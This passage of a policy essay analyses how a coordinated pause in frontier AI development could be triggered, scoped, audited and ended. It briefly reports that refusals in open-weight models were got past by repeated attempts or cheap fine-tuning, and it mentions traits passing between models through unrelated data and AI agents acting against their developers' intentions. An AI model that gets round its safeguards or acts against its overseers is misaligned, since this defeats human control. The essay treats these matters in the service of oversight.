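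A second test can reduce needless pauses. If the 140 flagged models take another test of the same quality, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, a model that fails both has an 81% chance of being dangerous. But requiring a model to fail both tests also lowers the share of dangerous models caught from 90% to 81%. A developer could pause briefly after its model fails the first test, and its rivals could pause only if the model also fails the second. This seems sensible for a coordinated pause, where each false alarm halts several companies.

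These numbers also support a higher safety threshold. If the flagged models each took one fresh test, 4.5 of the 45 dangerous ones and 85.5 of the 95 harmless ones would pass on average. A model that passed would therefore still have a 5% chance of being dangerous, the same as before any testing. It would have to pass a second fresh test to bring that chance down to 0.6%, the same as for a model that passed the first time. Both figures would be lower if the model had really been improved, and higher if the tests missed the same dangers.

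### Leaving room for delay

Capability can keep growing while people check a result and decide how to respond. Suppose the measured capability doubles every four months and three months pass between test and decision. In that time it grows by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.68. To stop work before the dangerous level, the trigger must be set no higher than about 60% of that level (1 ÷ 1.68).

| Capability doubles every | Trigger for a 1-month delay | Trigger for a 3-month delay | Trigger for a 6-month delay |
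|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 91% of the dangerous level | 74% | 55% |
| 4 months | 84% | 60% | 35% |
| 2 months | 71% | 35% | 13% |

A trigger that is right for one rate of progress may be wrong a year later. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the length of tasks that models can complete, gives METR's older estimate of the doubling time as seven months and puts the newer pace at about tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It also forecast a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A regulator that needs three months to act might set the trigger at 74% of the dangerous level, based on the older rate. At the newer pace, models would have reached about 132% of that level by the time the regulator acted.

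The actual delay can exceed the assumed three months. METR published its judgement of Anthropic's models from 15 July on 5 November, about 16 weeks later. By then Anthropic had finished training at least two more models. The trigger needs a further margin for measurement error, because a model's true capability may be above the trigger even when the estimate is below it.

### What the companies' thresholds measure

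Safety frameworks, the policies that link levels of capability or risk to required safeguards, already contain several kinds of thresholds. The table gives the definitions from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, alongside Anthropic's thresholds from 2026.

| Company | Help with weapons | AI research |
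|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with a basic technical background to make known biological or chemical weapons; a separate threshold for novel ones | AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one |
| OpenAI | "High": meaningful help for similar novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | "High": like giving every researcher a strong mid-career assistant. "Critical": fully automated research, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
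| Google DeepMind | Help for actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | AI progress substantially faster than historical rates; separately, full automation of any Google AI research team at similar cost |

The weapons thresholds are fairly close, though Google DeepMind defines its own partly by expected harm, so it mixes a capability threshold with a risk threshold. The thresholds for AI research are much further apart. If AI doubled the pace of progress at all three companies, Anthropic would reach its threshold, while OpenAI would be well short of the fivefold speed-up in its "Critical" level. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether doubling counts as "substantially faster". To coordinate a pause, the companies would need to share one definition.

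Most of these thresholds require stronger safeguards but do not stop work. OpenAI's "Critical" level comes closest to a danger threshold, because the 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez writes that Anthropic plans to respond to its research threshold with specific steps to make models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development.

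### Anthropic reaches its threshold for AI research

Anthropic and METR spent much of 2026 arguing over whether this threshold was near. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found inadequate support for its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic's case relied partly on a small staff survey with coarse questions, and METR thought it missed the possibility that research could accelerate sharply well before it was fully automated.

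In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in the private version, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its best guess was slightly under two, and it suspected that even this was an overestimate, but it also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. Readers of the public version could not tell how close the call was.

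The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff then worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models for free. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models.

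Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

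METR estimated, with uncertainty, that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. Anthropic's threshold concerns progress "attributable to AI", so if the total speed-up is twofold and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone raises the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just under the threshold. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the work.

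Readers cannot check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and quoted the company as saying it did so to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes would give others a roadmap for going faster. This is a reasonable concern about publishing the evidence, but it would not justify withholding it from a regulator that could keep it secret.

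Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that sceptics at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, speaking for themselves, criticised the lack of empirical rigour or pointed out that spending on compute was growing even faster than capability. The second objection is hard to reconcile with METR's finding on training compute, although spending on experiments and on running AI agents could still be part of the explanation. In contrast, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

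Days before METR published, Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the definition in its policy. In an amended filing of 10 November, it stated that it had met the definition, which applies whether the company observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Counting expected progress lets the company act before the measured figure is beyond dispute, like the safety margin in the delay example. It also gives the company wide discretion, because outsiders have even less access to its forecasts than to its test scores.

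### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei proposed a waiting period during which a developer may not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. He compared it to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

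A waiting period limits how many times a year a new model can help build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a 90-day wait allows about four. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. If each generation takes six weeks and depends fully on the last, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by a third, and a 90-day wait would more than triple it. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with the previous model during the wait. The rule also does not limit the size of each improvement.

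Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. If self-improvement needed six more generations to reach its most dangerous stage, as he supposes it might, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. Hyperdimensional, written by someone who works at OpenAI, raises the opposite concern. It would support laws against letting AI control the development of its successors without practical human oversight, but argues that fear of this is producing policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as inherently harmful. This objection has some force, because Amodei's rule does cover ordinary assistance under close human direction. A rule limited to unsupervised work would be narrower but much harder to check.

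The waiting period has one large practical advantage, which is that an inspector needs only dates and records of use. A limit on the speed of progress itself would need an agreed measure of speed, and the candidates give very different answers:

- Benchmark indexes measure what models can do, but METR's results ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. They also need internal data. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.
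- Code output is easy to count. In Anthropic's June essay, engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025. If coding took half of a researcher's time and became eight times faster, the whole job would go only about 1.8 times faster. A reader who commented on a post by Kwa about the eightfold figure described testing more ideas in code while finding good ones about as often as before.
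- Staff estimates are the loosest. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, while METR put the company's overall acceleration at about two.
- Revenue reflects what customers will pay for. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in 2026. But OpenAI grew at three to four times a year and Anthropic at ten. The total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

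A benchmark index that includes unreleased models seems the best of these. It could justify closer inspection when progress appears to double, but it is too imprecise for an automatic rule that stops work at 2.0 and permits it at 1.9.

### What would justify resuming?

A developer can rarely remove a dangerous capability without losing a useful one, since finding a security flaw takes much the same skill whether the aim is to exploit it or fix it. To resume work on the model, the developer will usually have to show that the work is safe despite the capability. Developers normally do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting, with evidence for each step. If a test found the model dangerously good at hacking, the developer might argue that few people can use the model, that monitoring would catch misuse quickly, and that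 an intruder could not steal the parameters. Reviewers could challenge each claim separately.

The value of a safety case depends on its reviewers. Amodei wants the law to require risk reports, but Mowshowitz does not know how to specify a report that a determined company would struggle to game. Safety cases have the same problem, so a regulator would want evidence that the developer does not control.

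Fresh tests provide some of the evidence needed to end a pause, if the regulator fixes the number of attempts in advance. Suppose a test misses a dangerous model 10% of the time. A developer that could take five independent versions of the test and report only its best result would have a 41% chance of passing with a dangerous model. Every attempt should therefore count, and the tests should include tasks the developer has not seen.

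Outside review can provide more. METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are a useful precedent for the access involved, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and controlled what METR published. A body that decides when work resumes would need to see the redacted material. Slow review is also less dangerous during a pause than before one because, if the pause holds, the capability under review does not advance, and delay costs money without reducing the safety margin.

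Alaga and Schuett expect other developers to want to resume before the company whose model failed does. Letting them do so is fair if their own models pass, but the company that reported the danger would fall behind its rivals, which would penalize honest testing. Requiring everyone to wait would remove that penalty but make each false alarm more disruptive.

Permission to resume could also come in stages, with separate evidence for training, use inside the company and public release. Anthropic has recently made separate decisions about each stage. It has delayed its next training run and put off the full internal deployment of one model, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has also paused the general release of new frontier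 models. According to Freedom Bunker, the condition for resuming general release is that Anthropic gets better at flagging misuse.

Amodei reported that the training delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That figure measures effort, so a failed attempt by an outside team to steal the model's parameters after the repairs would be better evidence for resuming.

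## Which other models would a pause cover, including those already released?

In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with strong hacking abilities. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and that every gain came from post-training, the further training that follows a model's main training run. If GLM-5.3 had failed a dangerous capability evaluation, a pause might also have covered GLM-5.2, which shares its base but hacks less well, or instead a rival's model that shares only its ability to hack.

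Alaga and Schuett leave open which other models a pause would cover. If developers decided for themselves, each would have a strong reason to conclude that its own model was different from the one that prompted the pause. A written rule avoids that problem, but it must cover rivals' models that pose the same danger without letting one failed test start a general moratorium.

### Compute, architecture and data

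Training compute is a poor measure of how similar two models are, just as it is a poor trigger for a pause. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train, a figure it labels speculative. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released six months later, is 5.8 × 10^24, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Despite this roughly 86-fold difference in compute, the two models have almost the same score on Epoch's capabilities index, 147.4 for Grok 4 and 148.2 for Kimi K2.5.

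Architecture, the arrangement of a network's layers and connections, has a similar weakness, since GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 have the same base but different abilities. Training data might be more informative, because a model is unlikely to become good at hacking without learning a lot about software. But developers train their models on much of the same public text, and they treat the parts that differ as trade secrets.

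### Descent from another model

A model fine-tuned from another usually keeps most of the original's abilities, which is a good reason to extend a pause on the original to models built from it. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the American coding platform Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5. If Kimi K2.5 failed a test, Composer 2 would be an obvious candidate for a pause, even though a different company in a different country made it.

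Companies do not always disclose which model they built theirs on. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for whether one model was built from another that requires only the ability to send prompts to the models. The tester sends the same short, random prompts to the suspected parent and child and records how often both produce the same next token (a word or part of a word). Because unrelated models sometimes agree by coincidence, the tester also compares the child with control models that cannot be its ancestors. The tester concludes that the suspected parent and child are related only if they agree significantly more often than the child does with every control, after correcting for multiple comparisons.

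Suppose the child agrees with the suspected parent on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%. With 100 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 8% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. With 1,000 prompts, that would happen less than once in 100,000 tests.

Nikolić and colleagues tried the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face. Between 90% and 95% of the links it reported were real, and it found 80% to 90% of the real links. The largest of these models had four billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. The researchers also assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test, but a company facing a pause might deliberately alter its model's outputs. Heavy retraining can also hide a link. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) deals with models that have several ancestors. In one kind of trial, its method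 must identify a model's parent and grandparent among ten candidates.

Distillation makes it harder to decide whether one model descends from another. A developer distils a model by training a new one on its outputs, and the two may share no parameters. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite federal investigations which found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* notes that several leading Chinese labs deny that distillation explains their progress. A rule that ignored distillation could miss a model that had learned a dangerous skill this way. But a rule covering any model trained on another's outputs might apply to almost every model, because so much text on the internet now comes from AI.

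Models may also pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data, an effect called subliminal learning. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, such as a favourite colour, and have it produce unrelated text. They remove anything that might hint at the trait and use the rest to fine-tune a "student" that starts from the same base model. The student can still acquire the trait.

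If dangerous tendencies spread like this, harmless-looking outputs from a failed model could contaminate other models with the same base. The evidence is mixed:

- *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) studied 30 colour preferences in a model with seven billion parameters. A transmitted preference also strengthened related ones, in clear clusters.
- *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), which follows traits through successive generations of models, describes an experiment that restarted from the base model in every round. Across seven traits, the trait faded or held steady, except in rare runs where it grew stronger and the model's writing got worse.
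- Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to LoRA, a cheap fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters. It disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model.

Most of this work concerns preferences, such as liking a colour, which are very different from abilities, such as breaking into a network. The findings are a good reason to retest a model trained on a failed model's outputs, but a weak reason to stop work on it.

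### Likeness inside the model

An auditor with access to two models' parameters could compare how they represent the same inputs. The auditor gives both models the same prompts and records the activations of one layer in each, which are the numbers the layer computes. This produces a table X for the first model and a table Y for the second, with a row for each prompt and a column for each unit in the layer. After subtracting each column's average from its entries, the auditor calculates linear centred kernel alignment, or linear CKA:

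CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² ÷ (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

Here ᵀ swaps a table's rows and columns, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The numerator is large when units in the two models rise and fall together from prompt to prompt. The denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1.

For example, suppose each layer has a single unit and the auditor uses three prompts. If the activations are (−1, 0, 1) in one model and (−2, 0, 2) in the other, the numerator is 4² = 16 and the denominator is 2 × 8 = 16, so CKA is 1. If the second model's activations are (−1, 1, 0) instead, CKA is 1² ÷ (2 × 2) = 0.25. CKA doesn't depend on the order of the units or the overall size of the activations, and the two layers can have different numbers of units.

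Linear CKA would be hard to use to decide which models a pause covers. Rival companies would have to let an auditor examine their parameters, and the score would depend on which layers and prompts the auditor chose. A dangerous skill may account for only a small part of what a layer represents, so two models could score 0.95 and still differ in that skill. Unrelated models may also score highly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that activations at similar depths are consistent across multiple networks.

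### Likeness in mistakes

Kim and colleagues measured similarity using only the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They took the questions that two models both got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

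A shared origin explains only part of this agreement. On the larger leaderboard, a shared company was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement, and a shared architecture with 7.6 points more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. In a newer test, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

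If models keep converging, a rule based on a fixed level of agreement would cover more of them every year, and eventually one failed test would pause every frontier model. Agreement on errors seems more useful as a clue that two models have an undisclosed common origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two. An investigator could follow up such a result with a provenance test.

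### Four rules applied to five models

Suppose a model called Ash was trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and scores 80% on a hacking test whose danger threshold is 50%. Five other hypothetical models might be similar to it.

| Model | Compute (10^26 operations) | Relation to Ash | Agreement with Ash when both are wrong | Hacking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birch, an earlier model from the same company | 3.5 | Same base | 85% | 20% |
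| Cedar, a rival's flagship | 5 | None | 70% | 78% |
| Elm, a small open-weight model | 0.3 | Trained on Ash's outputs | 72% | 60% |
| Fir, a rival's model for writing and translation | 6 | None | 60% | 10% |
| Hazel, a start-up's very efficient model | 0.8 | None | 63% | 82% |

Cedar, Elm and Hazel are above the danger threshold. The four rules give these results:

| Rule | Models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models stopped |
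|---|---|---|---|
| At least half of Ash's compute | Birch, Cedar, Fir | Elm, Hazel | Birch, Fir |
| Same base, or trained on Ash's outputs | Birch, Elm | Cedar, Hazel | Birch |
| At least 65% agreement on errors | Birch, Cedar, Elm | Hazel | Birch |
| At least 50% on the hacking test | Cedar, Elm, Hazel | None | None |

Lowering the error rule to 60% would catch Hazel, but it would also stop all five models. The hacking test looks perfect only because the example assumes it makes no mistakes. Someone would also have to run it on every model while work on the models continued.

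Descent and testing could work well together. Close relatives of the failed model would stop at once, and other frontier developers would have a short time, perhaps two weeks, to run the same test under an auditor's supervision. Birch could resume after passing, while Cedar and Hazel would stop after failing. Most cases would then depend on the danger threshold, so the lack of a general measure of similarity would be less of an obstacle than the 2023 response to Alaga and Schuett suggested. However, sharing a test widely makes it easier to train against, and a partly trained model may pass now and become dangerous later. Nobody could stop Elm, because people would already have downloaded it.

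### Which research is related?

Alaga and Schuett also don't define "related research", which could cover a lot of work after a failed hacking test. Z.ai titled its announcement of GLM-5.3 "Frontier Coding with Emergent Cyber Capabilities", which suggests that the model learned to hack through ordinary programming training. If so, banning only hacking research would not stop the training that produces this ability, and banning coding research would halt work on one of the industry's main products.

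Safety research can also make models more capable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers like those rated highly, which can make it both safer and more useful. Alaga and Schuett suggest limiting the data and computing power available for safety work during a pause, and setting a maximum acceptable gain in capability. An auditor could test a model before and after an experiment, and the developer could discard any version that exceeded the limit. This might work for a few large experiments, but it would be much harder with hundreds of small ones run by AI agents.

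A ban on new main training runs would be easier to define and would not restrict safety research. It would also have allowed Z.ai to build GLM-5.3, because all of that model's gains came from post-training.

### The jump after a pause

How much capability jumps after a pause depends on how much work continues during it. Suppose better algorithms make each unit of computing power three times as productive every year, and a company's stock of computing power doubles every year. If the company stops large training runs for 12 months but continues everything else, its first run afterwards could use six times as much effective compute as its last. After a six-month pause, it could use about 2.4 times as much.

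Without the pause, the company might have reached the same level by the same date, but it would probably have trained and tested several models along the way. The pause removes these intermediate steps, so a dangerous ability could appear with little warning. In the 12-month example, halving the rate of algorithmic progress would reduce the jump from sixfold to about 3.5-fold. Alaga and Schuett repeat earlier advice that developers should plan other projects for computing power left idle by a pause. If those projects are experiments on better algorithms, the jump will be larger.

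A gradual restart would restore the missing steps. If each new run could use at most 1.5 times the effective compute of the previous one, the company would need five runs to use its full sixfold increase, with tests after each. Effective compute is difficult to measure because it requires estimating how much the algorithms have improved. A regulator could instead limit how much a model's capability may rise before the next round of testing.

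### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer that offers its model through an online service can withdraw it, block some users or restrict only risky requests. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers permanently lose these options when they release a model's weights. Anyone can then keep a copy, pass it on and run it unmonitored on their own computer.

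Some protection remains in the model itself, because its developer can train it to refuse harmful requests. But AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse this training easily. In AISI's tests, a few repeated attempts got past the refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. The House committees estimated that removing the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model would cost a few thousand dollars in computing power.

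A pause could still stop a developer from improving an open model and require companies to remove it from their products. Finding all of them would be difficult, because people can adapt and rename a model before building it into a product. Criminals would keep using it. The House committees cite public reports that someone used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October.

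### How far behind are open models?

The lag between closed and open models determines how soon a dangerous ability found in a closed model might become available to everyone. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures the time from when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score to the release of that open model's weights. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of the lag in general ability and in hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models* compares results on nine public and eight private benchmarks.

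| Estimate | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 64 days on release in November, 93 days by 3 December; Amazon Ergo, the leading US open model: 175 days on release |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January 2026 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
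| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Various abilities | 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks, 8 to 10 on private ones |

The longer lag on private benchmarks suggests that public scores overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because training data includes some of the questions. Measuring by release date may also understate the lag, since companies can reach a score internally well before they release the model. AISI's figure for the lag could be slightly too high, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

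AISI based its result mainly on GLM-5.2. On narrow hacking tasks, it matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

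The House committees are more alarmed and conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They report that in September an American developer found Zhipu's newest model, presumably GLM-5.3, comparable at building complete exploits on its own to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced five months earlier. Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind covers hacking more broadly, so the two findings could both be right if open models are closest behind on exploits.

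### What the lag means for the length of a pause

If closed developers pause and open developers do not, the pause can delay misuse of a dangerous ability only until an open model catches up. METR's judgement of Anthropic's July models appeared after about 16 weeks. If an open model caught up about 26 weeks after the closed model's planned release, a review of that length would leave ten weeks to install safeguards and repair vulnerable software. If the lag were 64 days, as it was for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the ability would be public before the review ended. Finding the danger two months before the planned release would add two months to the time available in either case, which is another reason to test during training.

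A longer pause could still be worthwhile because it would delay models more dangerous than the one that failed and give researchers time to study models that might act against their developers' wishes. Progress on the open models might also slow if their developers rely on distilling closed ones. Tom's Hardware reports that export controls on chips and stronger defences against distillation could widen Chinese models' lag to as much as nine months.

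AISI regards the lag as time for people who defend computer systems to prepare. They must use it carefully, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working attacks before users had received the updates, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

### The case for open release

Open models have large benefits, which anyone designing a pause would have to weigh against the risk of misuse. According to AISI, people can run them privately, adapt them to particular tasks and rely on them not to change or disappear. Some safety research also requires access to a model's weights. Mozilla gives examples that have little to do with frontier models, such as speech models for the Māori language and a small model that runs on a farmer's phone without a signal and diagnoses disease in cassava plants.

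AISI estimated that, at list prices, one long run of its simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Low prices help both attackers and small organisations that want to check their own defences.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos of the safety organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware group can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. He argues that the industry should not open-source dangerous capabilities.

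Both positions would allow most open models. Diagnosing cassava disease doesn't require a dangerous frontier model, and GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face even though it was months behind the best closed models. The dispute is about the few open models that come close to a danger threshold. Those models can't be recalled once released, which seems a strong reason to wait.

### What could a developer or government do before release?

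In a staged release, a developer would first offer the model through an online service, then give the weights to selected researchers, and publish them only if no serious problem appeared. Outside testers would need to test the model with its safeguards removed, since someone will remove them once the weights are public. The delay keeps the decision reversible for longer and gives defenders more time to prepare. It doesn't change the danger of publishing the weights, and a rival's open release could make the delay pointless.

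Tamper-resistant safeguards are meant to make a dangerous ability expensive to recover, even for someone who has the weights. A developer might leave dangerous material out of the training data or train the model to withstand later fine-tuning. Raising the cost of removing safeguards from $3,000 to $300,000, for example, would deter many amateurs but probably not a state or a rich criminal group. Leaving out dangerous material seems more promising for biological weapons than for hacking, because hacking draws on ordinary programming knowledge. AISI says that no current approach guarantees safety, but that combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

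A law could forbid publishing the weights of any model above a danger threshold. This would be narrower than a general ban on open models, which Mozilla says Washington debated in the summer of 2026 and declined to adopt. Alternatively, the law could let developers publish a model once it is a fixed number of months behind the frontier. That rule is easier to apply, but if progress is fast, a model six months behind may still be very dangerous. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not appear to cover open models.

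Any such limit would have to deal with American companies' already wide use of Chinese open models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August, 60% of American demand on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. OpenRouter's records don't cover models that companies run on their own computers.

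The House committees' report, published on 20 November by their Republican chairmen, examined the use of Chinese open-weight models at Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the developer of Cursor. Its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, and creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models in each product (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Such a list would help regulators find models derived from one that failed a test.

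Uren finds the report vague about the specific risks of Chinese models, since any AI system may contain flaws that are hard to detect, but he supports its call for American open models. Mint reports that the proposed programme would combine public computing power, shared evaluation facilities and lawful access to American frontier models for training. Using frontier models to train open ones could shorten the lag between them and leave defenders less time. But a US regulator could require an American developer to test its model and delay publishing the weights, which it has no power to require of Moonshot or Z.ai.

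## Who would check that developers have stopped?

Before a coordinated pause starts, an auditor has to judge whether a model has crossed the danger threshold. That judgment depends on who the auditor is and how much the company lets them see. Once the pause starts, someone has to confirm that every developer it covers has stopped, which depends mostly on knowing what those developers are using their chips for.

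### One auditor or several?

The 2023 response argued that Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor was unlikely to keep the whole market. Auditing makes money, and the large accounting firms build expert teams to enter new fields. Unless the law required a single auditor, the response predicted, each developer would look for an auditor competent enough to be credible but lenient enough to let the developer's own opinion prevail. Auditors would then compete for clients by being less strict, and rival auditors would have to agree on the terms of any pause across companies.

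Financial auditing gives good reason to take this objection seriously. Companies generally choose and pay their own auditors. Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001, and it earned more from Enron for other services than for the audit. In 2002 the US Congress restricted the consulting that auditors may sell to the companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects and disciplines audit firms. Several audit firms still compete, so an industry can have more than one auditor if someone supervises them all. But financial auditors also work from detailed accounting standards, and AI auditors have nothing comparable yet.

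Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. This non-profit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess AI companies, so they helped write proposals that could apply to their own employers.

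Licensing can exclude incompetent auditors, but the licensed ones would still compete for clients and so have an incentive to please them. Assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund would deal with that incentive directly. The best evidence comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants used to choose and pay their own environmental auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment, published in 2013, in which some plants received randomly assigned auditors. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, other inspectors repeated some of their measurements, and in the second year accurate auditors earned more. False reports that a plant met the limit fell by 80%, and the plants cut their pollution.

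The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much assignment or the common fund achieved alone. Repeating a measurement at the same chimney is a fairly quick check on an auditor's honesty. AI audits are harder to check this way, because two honest auditors could disagree about whether a model is dangerous. AI also has few qualified auditors, and one of them, METR, works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A common fund still seems worthwhile, because a developer could not punish a strict auditor by withdrawing its fee.

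METR has already come close to being a mutual auditor, though without the power to pause anything. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. METR used this access to assess the risk of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' intentions. The pilot is good evidence that rivals will accept the same evaluator, but they might be much less willing if a bad result could stop their work.

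### How much must an auditor see?

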